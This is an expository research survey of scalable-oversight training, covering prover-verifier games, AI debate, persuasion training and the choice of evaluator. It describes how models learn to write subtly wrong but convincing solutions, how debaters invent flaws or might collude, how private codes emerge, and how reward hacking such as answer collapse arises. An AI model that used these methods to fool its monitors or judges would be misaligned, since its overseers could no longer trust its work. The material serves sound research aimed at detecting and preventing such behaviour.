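Unlike a frozen judge, the verifier can improve, because each new version trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one. Labeling the training examples requires an answer key.

The prover's reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for its batch. A solution that scores below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution that scores above the average gets the difference between the two, which is made negative if the answer doesn't suit the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one).

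Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a fixed penalty to every solution whose answer didn't suit the role that wrote it, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution without checking the mathematics. With the better reward, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

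Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes or made no sense. Later ones often had a single error. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover set out every step clearly but wrote that 1,150/400 is 3.25. It rounded this up to 4 gallons, or $100 per flatmate. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each.

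Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate provers to fool them, using three different rewards. A verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Against a verifier built with a thousandth, two of the attacks kept succeeding until a late round. A still smaller verifier made training unstable and led to degenerate solutions, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they had not tuned the training for every size.

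Human checkers took no part in the training, so their judgments are a more independent test. Seventy-five contractors made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. Over the training rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

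The contractors also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, which suggests that solutions that fool a small model tend to fool people too. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, and practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the finding holds, the training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The helpful and sneaky provers share weights, as Kenton and colleagues' generator and critic do, so the deployed model was also trained to write convincing errors.

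In one variant, which is closer to ordinary persuasion training, the prover had no roles and its only reward was the verifier's score. Its accuracy eventually collapsed within a round, as in the overoptimisation studies, but this generally took longer in later rounds, and with some later verifiers it did not happen during the full 8,000 steps. Retraining the verifier can therefore reduce exploitation even when the prover's reward does not depend on whether its solutions are correct. But in the same pilot, people did not become significantly better at checking this prover's solutions.

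### What checkability costs

Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only to get the right answer, and it became more accurate than the helpful prover. They call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". But the more accurate prover's solutions worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors' judgments worsened most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

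*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues had suspected that this gap is larger than it needs to be, because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. They proposed using a second model to turn the rough work into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with a solver, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which they first trained only to answer correctly. They then froze the solver and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The translator had a faithful role, in which it had to keep the solver's final answer, and a sneaky role, in which it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

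| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy in the third row almost entirely reflects the solver's. There is only limited evidence that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round, but they did not test human readers. Their comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

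The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, so the translator's handling of wrong answers matters. In the theory, the translator presents a wrong answer so that the verifier can recognise it as wrong. The experiment's reward encourages this only weakly. It penalises a translation of a wrong answer for convincing the verifier more than average, but it penalises a less convincing translation even more.

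A faithful translation also matches only the solver's answer, not how the solver found it. This is acceptable for a mathematical claim, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. But such a translation would not help someone who wants to learn from a model's reasoning why it acted as it did.

### Teaching without giving away the answer

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* uses a right-answer reward. The teacher, a model with 7 billion parameters, sees a problem and its full solution and writes an explanation that connects them. A student model of the same size then reads the problem and the explanation. The teacher's reward is

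reward = understanding − 3 × surprise

Understanding is the average log-probability that the student gives to the words of the known solution, plus 0.01 times the log-probability of the least likely word. Surprise measures how much the student's predictions for each word of the explanation differ from the teacher's. It is the average KL divergence over those words plus 0.01 times the largest. Only the teacher is given the solution when making these predictions.

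Without the surprise term, the teacher could earn a high reward by copying the solution into its first line. The student would then assign the solution a high probability without learning how to reach it. The surprise term penalises this because a student that has seen only the problem assigns the solution a low probability. After a series of sensible steps, that probability is much higher, so a good explanation can still state the solution.

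The penalty can be too small to deter an unexplained leap. Suppose that a 1,000-word explanation contains one such leap, to a word that the teacher gives a probability of 99% and the student 1%. If both give the remaining probability to one other word, the divergence at the leap is about 4.5. This adds 0.0045 to the average and at most 0.045 through the term for the largest divergence, so the reward falls by no more than 0.15. If the leap also raises the student's average log-probability for the solution by 0.3, the teacher's reward still increases overall.

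A better safeguard is to train new students on the explanations and test them on other problems, where a leaked answer doesn't help. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). The comparison uses cleaned-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

| Student | No further training | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Teacher's explanations |
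|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 1,000 examples | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion, 17,000 examples | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion, 1,000 examples | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion, 17,000 examples | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The leads with 17,000 examples are small, given that AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 1.1 points of the average. But the teacher was ahead in all four comparisons, and its explanations helped a student more than four times its size. The teacher also wrote explanations for Countdown, the number puzzle in Simonds and colleagues' experiment, without having trained on it. Students that learned from these explanations did better than a model trained directly on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

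These results make wholesale leaking unlikely, but they don't show that each explanation is sound. The paper cites earlier work arguing that the structure of reasoning examples may matter more to a student than their correctness. The surprise term penalises unexpected words, not false ones. If the student already simplifies fractions by cancelling digits, then cancelling the 6s in 16/64 would incur little penalty, and it gives the right answer, 1/4. The frozen student cannot develop a private code with the teacher, but neither model is rewarded for finding flaws in an explanation.

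### Training the listener

The listener can also learn when to change its answer. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) argues that a model trained only to resist persuasion will reject corrections as well as falsehoods. It proposes persuasion-balanced training, which uses examples of both.

Two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a program collects several replies, such as one that concedes and one that holds firm, and continues the conversation from each. A reply's score is 1 if it gives the right answer and 0 if not, plus the scores of all the replies that directly follow it:

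score of a reply = own correctness + sum of the scores of the next replies

A right answer that leads to two more right answers scores 3. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same remark. Because the scores depend on an answer key, ending the disagreement does not by itself raise a reply's score.

The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on new conversations. The other speaker challenges a right answer in half of them and corrects a wrong one in the rest.

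| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training also stopped the model from giving in when a user expressed doubt. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%. When the untrained 70-billion-parameter model held discussions with a weaker partner, the pair averaged 75% if the partner answered first and 69% if the larger model did. Balanced training narrowed this difference to about 2 points.

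Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked what makes a balanced model change its answer. Using an 8-billion-parameter version, they could predict its decision 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This protects well against bluster, but it suggests that the model relies more on how plausible each answer seems to it than on the argument. That works for trivia, where a model often recognises an answer that it failed to recall. It would work less well when the explainer knows more than the listener and the true answer seems implausible.

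### Can a checkable solution be unsound?

Kirchner and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. A solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s would therefore go into the verifier's training examples as correct. The verifier would probably still learn to give low scores to solutions that cancel digits, because the trick usually gives a wrong answer. Training would do much less to lower its scores for a flaw that seldom changes the answer, such as assuming without proof that a pattern continues.

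A clearly presented solution can also be wrong and still convince the verifier. Anyone who does the division in the paint solution will find the error, but the verifier gave it a high score. Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade separate portions of the sneaky solutions. The average grade rose over the rounds, while the lowest grade in each solution stayed very low. An argument can therefore become sounder in most of its steps and still fail because of one bad step.

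A reader who finds a prover's solutions checkable can therefore catch errors that lead to wrong answers, or at least the errors that a prover has discovered with a certain amount of training. The reader may still accept an unsound solution if its answer is right.

### What correct-answer rewards do to reasoning

These weaknesses count less heavily against listener rewards because rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably produce good reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of puzzle and mainly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR.

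A score called causal importance measures whether the model used its reasoning. It is computed by cutting the reasoning off at each point and checking how likely the model's final answer already is. The score is 0 if the answer is equally likely at every point, which means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it from the rest, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Vague reasoning tends to score badly because GPT-4o-mini needs the question to interpret it.

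Accuracy improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On one task that involved rearranging tables of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need to reason on many of these tasks, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores were low, this copy was about 5 points more accurate on average. Where at least one score was high, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Rewarding correct answers thus seems to preserve useful reasoning only when the model needs it to find the answer.

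A reward for correct answers does not directly reward or penalize the reasoning, so the text can become uninformative. Unlike persuasion training, though, it does not reward the model for making a false argument convincing.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning while still rewarding correct answers. On eight of the weakest tasks, they first had the model imitate explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 of these examples, sufficiency reached about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, versus less than 0.1 without them, and accuracy also improved. They then dropped o3-mini's explanations and added either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the reward. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same.

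The sufficiency reward brings a listener back into training, along with the risk that the model will exploit it. The model could raise its score by restating the question in its reasoning, so that the listener no longer needs to see the question itself. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

But neither score measures whether the reasoning is sound. A clear argument for a wrong answer can get full marks for sufficiency, and a false step can have high causal importance if the model relies on it. The correct-answer part of the reward discourages unsound reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer, so cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 would still earn full marks.

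## When two debaters, or a persuader and its evaluator, could collude

Rewarding a persuader based on a listener's reaction works only if the listener is a fair test, and it isn't one if it gets more reward for going along with the persuader. Debate has a similar weakness if the critic gets more reward for not pointing out the generator's errors. Both would be collusion, but different rewards encourage each kind.

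### When cooperation pays for debaters

Debaters cannot raise their combined reward by colluding in the zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues, or under the rewards of Kenton and colleagues, *r* and 1 − *r*, which always add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution 30% of its votes after an honest critique and 90% after a friendly one. A friendly critic loses 0.6 and the generator gains 0.6, so their total stays the same. If the generator helps the critic equally in another debate, both end up with what they would have earned by competing.

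*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy, when their rewards are not zero-sum. Rewarding draws too highly can create this incentive. If each side gets 0.5 for a draw, the total stays at 1, but if each gets 0.6, the total rises to 1.2. Two evenly matched debaters would then score higher by always drawing than by competing for an average of 0.5, and they could aim for a draw by saying little that the judge can test.

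Penalties also make the players' total reward variable. Kenton and colleagues subtract reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit, and a player that fails to format its private reasoning correctly gets −1 instead of its usual reward. Suppose that a critique or rebuttal over the limit wins 0.2 in votes from an opponent who stays brief, but brings its writer a penalty of 0.1. The table gives the generator's reward, then the critic's.

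| | Critic stays brief | Critic writes too much |
|---|---|---|
| Generator stays brief | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.6 |
| Generator writes too much | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side earns more by writing too much, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both kept their texts short. Cooperation would do no harm here, because the developer also wants short texts. A penalty above 0.2 would make short texts the best choice for each side without cooperation.

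A penalty for errors that the opponent exposes would be more dangerous. Suppose each debater has made one error and loses 0.3 of its reward if the other exposes it. If both errors are exposed, each debater ends up with 0.2 instead of 0.5, so both do better if neither mentions the other's error. The developer can remove this joint gain by adding the 0.3 to the opponent's reward, which keeps the total reward at 1.

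Training may not produce a truce between the two players, even when both would gain from a lasting one. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm compares versions of a single turn, and a critique that spares the generator wins fewer votes than one that attacks it, so training makes sparing critiques less likely. An algorithm that rewarded both players for their combined score would remove this obstacle.

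*The Alignment Waltz* has two models cooperate toward a shared goal of producing responses that are safe and do not refuse harmless requests. Cooperation suits tasks where the final response can be measured reliably. If the measure is faulty, neither model has an incentive to expose the fault.

### Shared weights and models that already want to cooperate

When one model plays both debaters, their rewards still add up to 1, and each turn is still trained on its own reward. Shared weights could make coordination easier, though, because two copies of one model may independently arrive at the same plan or signal. They cannot negotiate in their private reasoning, since neither can read the other's.

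The payoffs are also a poor guide to how a model behaves before training has changed it. A model might start out disposed to protect its copies, or with a goal that both copies serve by misleading the judge. The copy acting as critic would then let wrong solutions pass, even though doing so earns it a low reward.

Training can correct collusion only if the critic sometimes attacks a wrong solution. Suppose it does so once in 10,000 attempts. Over 1,000 debates with eight sampled critiques each, the chance of at least one attack is about 55%. That attack would probably score far above the other seven critiques, and training would reinforce it. Collusion could therefore survive a long training run only if it were extremely consistent or confined to questions that seldom come up.

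### Debaters told to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested how training affects players that start out trying to mislead. They told the generator to solve each problem correctly in its private reasoning, then write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. In one condition with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

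Accuracy started much lower than in runs with ordinary instructions but peaked at a similar level. Early in training, the generator made unexplained leaps and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Late in training, its solutions looked the same as those of a generator with ordinary instructions.

At first the critic missed blatant errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. Later it reported arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the weakened judge accepted these claims, which made its verdicts worse. The generator's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

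Comparing the instructions with the rewards helps explain the difference.

| Instruction | Does the reward favour it? |
|---|---|
| Generator writes a convincing wrong solution | Only if the judge accepts it at least as readily as a correct one |
| Critic defends a wrong solution | No, because each vote for the generator costs the critic |
| Critic invents a flaw in a correct solution | Yes, if the judge believes it |

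Only the instruction to defend wrong solutions would have made the critic collude with the generator, and the reward worked against it. The fabrications that persisted were attacks on the generator, which the reward favours even when the critic has ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the generator dropped its instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. But with the weakened judge and no critic, the generator learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training, then learned to exploit the judge.

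Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. The misbehaviour here came from an instruction in the text the model read, so training only had to teach the model to ignore it. The model could still solve the problems, and its instructions told it to do so before adding the mistake. A disposition from earlier training would instead be in the weights, might appear only in certain situations, and could include a tendency to hide.

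This was also a weak test of collusion, because the players had no instruction to work together. The generator's prompt described the critic as an opponent who might scrutinise its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows what happened when two models each tried to mislead the judge, not what happens when models conspire. In a 2026 study, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters told to coordinate on certain questions agreed less often on those questions than on others, so agreement did not explain the study's results.

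### Rewarding an evaluator for agreement

A frozen judge has nothing to gain from colluding, because it earns no reward. A persuader might still try to bribe or threaten it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that the persuader would not need to be able to keep its promises, as long as the judge believed them.

An evaluator that learns can gain from collusion if its reward depends on agreeing with the persuader. Suppose the persuader is right on 60% of questions, and the evaluator can either accept everything or check each answer. If it checks, its verdict is right 90% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. The table gives the evaluator's average reward.

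| Evaluator's rule | Rewarded for accepting | Rewarded for correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Check each answer | 0.58 | 0.90 |

If both models are rewarded whenever the evaluator accepts an answer, they can collude using any shared code. The persuader could end every answer with the same phrase, and the evaluator could accept any answer that contains it. Both would earn the maximum reward whether the answers were true or false. Scoring the evaluator against known answers penalises this code, because the evaluator would also accept the 40% of answers that are wrong.

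The developer may know the answers to only some questions. Let *k* be the share with known answers, and suppose the evaluator can't tell which questions these are. If it still earns a reward for accepting on the rest, its average reward is

accepting everything: (1 − *k*) × 1 + *k* × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4*k*

checking: (1 − *k*) × 0.58 + *k* × 0.9 = 0.58 + 0.32*k*

Checking earns more reward than agreeing only when *k* is above about 58%. If the evaluator earns nothing on questions without a known answer, agreeing earns 0.6*k* and checking earns 0.9*k*, so checking earns more for any *k* above zero. A few known answers can therefore give the evaluator the right incentive, provided that agreement earns it nothing on the other questions. The verifiers in the prover-verifier games learn from correct labels in this way.

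### Speakers and listeners that drifted away from English

Known answers can keep a code accurate, but they don't make it readable to anyone else. Researchers saw this in earlier work on pairs of small neural networks that learned to communicate. Messages that started out as English gradually lost their ordinary form or meaning, which the researchers called language drift.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. The French–English model received a higher reward when its partner gave a higher probability to the correct German sentence, while the partner learned to produce that sentence from whatever English it received. The reward did not require the English to be a good translation.

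The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English–German model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

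When both models learned, the German improved while the English got much worse. The English had become a private code, but it still carried the right meaning, since the German could not have improved otherwise. The models could get about three-quarters of the gain without changing the English, and they did better still when the reward kept them close to English, so the private code was not the best way to do the task.

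Two models can write fluent sentences and still use them as a private code. In Lee and colleagues' example, the models could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The picture reward discourages this because the sentence has to fit the scene.

A message can even be fluent and true and still carry a private meaning. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker described one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. When the two invented their own language from scratch, they succeeded 98% of the time on difficult pairs of pictures, but people who received the same messages did no better than chance.

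In a stricter version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture. In some runs the researchers also trained the networks that process the images, and in others they kept those networks fixed.

| Image networks that learned | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Speaker's | 92% | 90% |
| Speaker's and listener's | 96% | 88% |

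When the pair could adapt more, they understood each other better, but people understood them less well. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". This was true of both pictures, so a person checking the sentence would have found nothing wrong with it, yet the listener picked the right picture. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

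In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reduced drift without adding a rule about grammar or meaning. They repeatedly copied a model, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages. This also improved performance on the task.

These pairs resemble a persuader and an evaluator that learn together, but their task gave neither side a reason to deceive. They show that private codes can arise without a motive to deceive, though not that a language model would use one to get false answers accepted.

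### A majority vote that settled on 0

More recently, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreement without using any known answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, they had the model write 16 responses to each question. They treated the most common final answer as correct, and a response earned 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it did not.

On science questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated problems, including a sugar solution problem whose correct answer was 68.4 grams and one about a moment of inertia. The responses earned the full reward because they all agreed with each other. The correct answers still appeared in the model's reasoning, so it could still solve these problems.

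An answer can win such a vote with little support. If three of the 16 responses say 0 and the other 13 all give different answers, 0 counts as correct and training makes it more common. If a policy always answers 0, its responses always match the majority, whereas real attempts at hard problems sometimes won't. This may explain how the collapse began, though Rahman and colleagues don't test it.

Whether this counts as collusion depends on whether 16 samples from one model are separate parties. Each response earns more reward when the others match it, which is the same incentive an evaluator has when it is rewarded for accepting. But the responses come from the same weights and are generated without any communication between them. They match because training made one output more likely on every question.

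Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues also suggests that coordination is not needed to explain the collapse. When they rewarded each response for the model's own confidence, without comparing it with other responses, performance collapsed in every setting. The run that ended in 0 is better described as reward hacking. It shows how an agreement reward can favour a code with no connection to the truth, but not that two separate models would find one.

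### Testing with an unrelated judge

There is very little direct evidence of collusion in persuasion training. In the debate experiments on mathematics, critics caused problems by attacking correct solutions, whereas a colluding critic would protect its partner. The clearest examples of private codes come from small networks in picture and translation games. A researcher who suspects that a persuader and its evaluator are colluding therefore has to distinguish collusion from an ordinary weakness in the evaluator.

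One way to test for collusion is to show the wrong answers that the evaluator accepted to an unrelated judge, ideally one from another developer that had no part in the training. The answers should fail with this judge if they rely on a private code that the persuader and its evaluator learned together, but they should still persuade it if they exploit a blind spot the judges share, as many of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment did.

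An answer can fail to transfer to a new evaluator even if nobody coordinated. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers to tell a frozen listener, which could not adapt to them, which of three pictures to pick. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 word fragments, the speaker succeeded 98% of the time with that listener and 37% with a new one, where chance was 33%. Only about 1% of the speaker's output overlapped with the vocabulary of the picture descriptions.

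Only the speaker adapted, so it had learned a one-sided exploit. The listener interpreted nonsense with high confidence, and the speaker found nonsense messages that led it to the right choice. Training the speaker against 30 separately trained listeners narrowed the gap between old and new listeners and raised the overlap to 48%, because the listeners disagreed about unfamiliar messages.

A second training run with the evaluator frozen helps separate these cases.

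| Evaluator during training | Unrelated judge also accepts | Unrelated judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Probably a shared blind spot | Weakness peculiar to that evaluator |
| Learning | Probably a shared blind spot | Private code, or a peculiar weakness |

If the failure to transfer appears only when the evaluator learns, mutual adaptation is the likely cause. Lazaridou and colleagues compared learning and frozen listeners, using a speaker that chose among machine-written captions. When the listener learned alongside it, the speaker succeeded 92% of the time with that listener and 81% with people. With a frozen listener, the rates were 93% and 86%. Freezing the listener reduced the gap from 11 points to 7, which suggests that mutual adaptation accounted for only part of it.

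The judge must also be unrelated to the models that might be colluding. Two copies of a model might settle on a signal that other models from the same developer would recognise. If the judge were one of those models, it would respond to the signal too, and a private code would look like a shared blind spot.

With debaters, the researcher can replace the critic instead. If a separately trained critic points out errors that the generator's usual partner did not, the partner may be colluding or may just be less skilled. To find out which, the researcher can show the partner the same errors in solutions by an unfamiliar generator. If the partner points them out there, lack of skill does not explain why it failed to do so before.

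## How the choice of evaluator changes the result

An unrelated judge can expose a private code, but it may still accept the same wrong answers as the judge used in training. Zhou measured how often this happens with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned to write more convincing wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Zhou showed the model's answers to judges of other sizes and from other developers that were not used in its training.

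### Larger judges and judges from other developers

The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, in one of Zhou's three training runs. The margin is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, so a judge with a margin of zero accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Margin before | Margin after |
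|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 31.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.5% | 83.3% | 36.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.9% | 76.6% | 37.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% | 56.8% | 27.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76.4% | 91.8% | 20.7 points | 5.1 points |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the policy's training, although the policy had practised on only one judge. Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose the least, by 9 points, but it also accepted fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%), so its margin between the two fell by 19 points.

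Larger Qwen3 judges did only modestly better than smaller ones. The 14-billion-parameter judge, 3.5 times the size of the policy, still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers. A bigger difference in ability may help more, since Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 16 times the size of its policy and accepted few wrong answers.

Training against another developer's judge from the start did not prevent the problem either. When Zhou trained the Qwen3 policy on the Llama judge's verdicts, the judge–truth gap still reached about 40 points.

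Judges can share errors before any training. In Zhou's programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged programs it had written itself and accepted 45% of the wrong ones. Gemma accepted 60% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 26%. All three accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, compared with about 7% if their errors had been unrelated.

### Judges that are the policy, or resemble it

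In many experiments on single-persuader training, the judge is a copy of the policy. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave an early reason to worry about this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. When two models compared the same pair of summaries, each tended to favour its own, so at least one of them was wrong when they disagreed.

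GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, and found that the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell with this ability. They treat this as evidence, but not proof, that self-recognition causes the preference.

A model that prefers its own summary to another model's may simply have written the better one, and there is no answer key to check this against. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested self-preference on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On pairs where exactly one answer was right, the strongest judges were mostly correct when they chose their own. Qwen2.5-72B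 was correct in 97% of such cases in mathematics.

When the same model's answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. In the other 4, it chooses its own wrong answer about 3.4 times. It is then right in about 97% of the cases where it favours itself, even though it chooses wrongly in most of the pairs where its own answer is wrong.

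Chen and colleagues also report that judging accuracy rises with the number of problems a model solves, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Part of this correlation comes from the test's design. One of the two answers is always the judge's own, so a strong model would score well as a judge even if it chose its own answer every time.

The 86% matters more than the 97% for persuasion training because a policy's wrong answers are often ones its copy would also give. This makes the copy a poor judge of the answers that most need to be rejected.

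Using a different model avoids this only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

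Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher grades to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and grade averaged 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

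More accurate models also resemble good judges more closely, which accounts for some of the correlation. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. They could not make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities, so the study does not prove that similarity causes the higher grades.

They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. The judges in both studies are open models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. If the trend has continued, though, choosing a judge from another company gives less protection than it used to.

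### Panels of judges

A developer could require several judges to agree before accepting an answer. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are unrelated, all three accept only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them.

Most of this benefit disappears if the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose each judge accepts 95% of one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of the total, and about 12% of the rest. Each judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, but all three now accept about 9%, roughly eleven times the 0.8% they would accept if their errors were independent. A model rewarded for passing the panel can then learn to write mainly the first kind. If all its wrong answers were of that kind, the panel would accept 86% of them.

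Zhou tested a panel of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Llama and Gemma on the trained policy's answers. In the run shown above, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers even when all three judges had to agree. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges removed hardly any errors. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average.

In that run, the panel accepted 581 wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, it would still have accepted about 497, or 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge was so lenient. Correlation therefore explains only part of the failure. The panel also accepted only 64% of correct answers, about 9 points above its rate for wrong answers.

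Some of the shared errors were new. After training, the panel accepted wrong answers on 255 questions where it had not done so before. On 117 of these, none of the three judges had accepted the policy's earlier answer, so training had produced errors that convinced the whole panel, and not only in cases that were already borderline.

Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Training against three judges at once seems to have taught the policy to make errors that judges in general accept.

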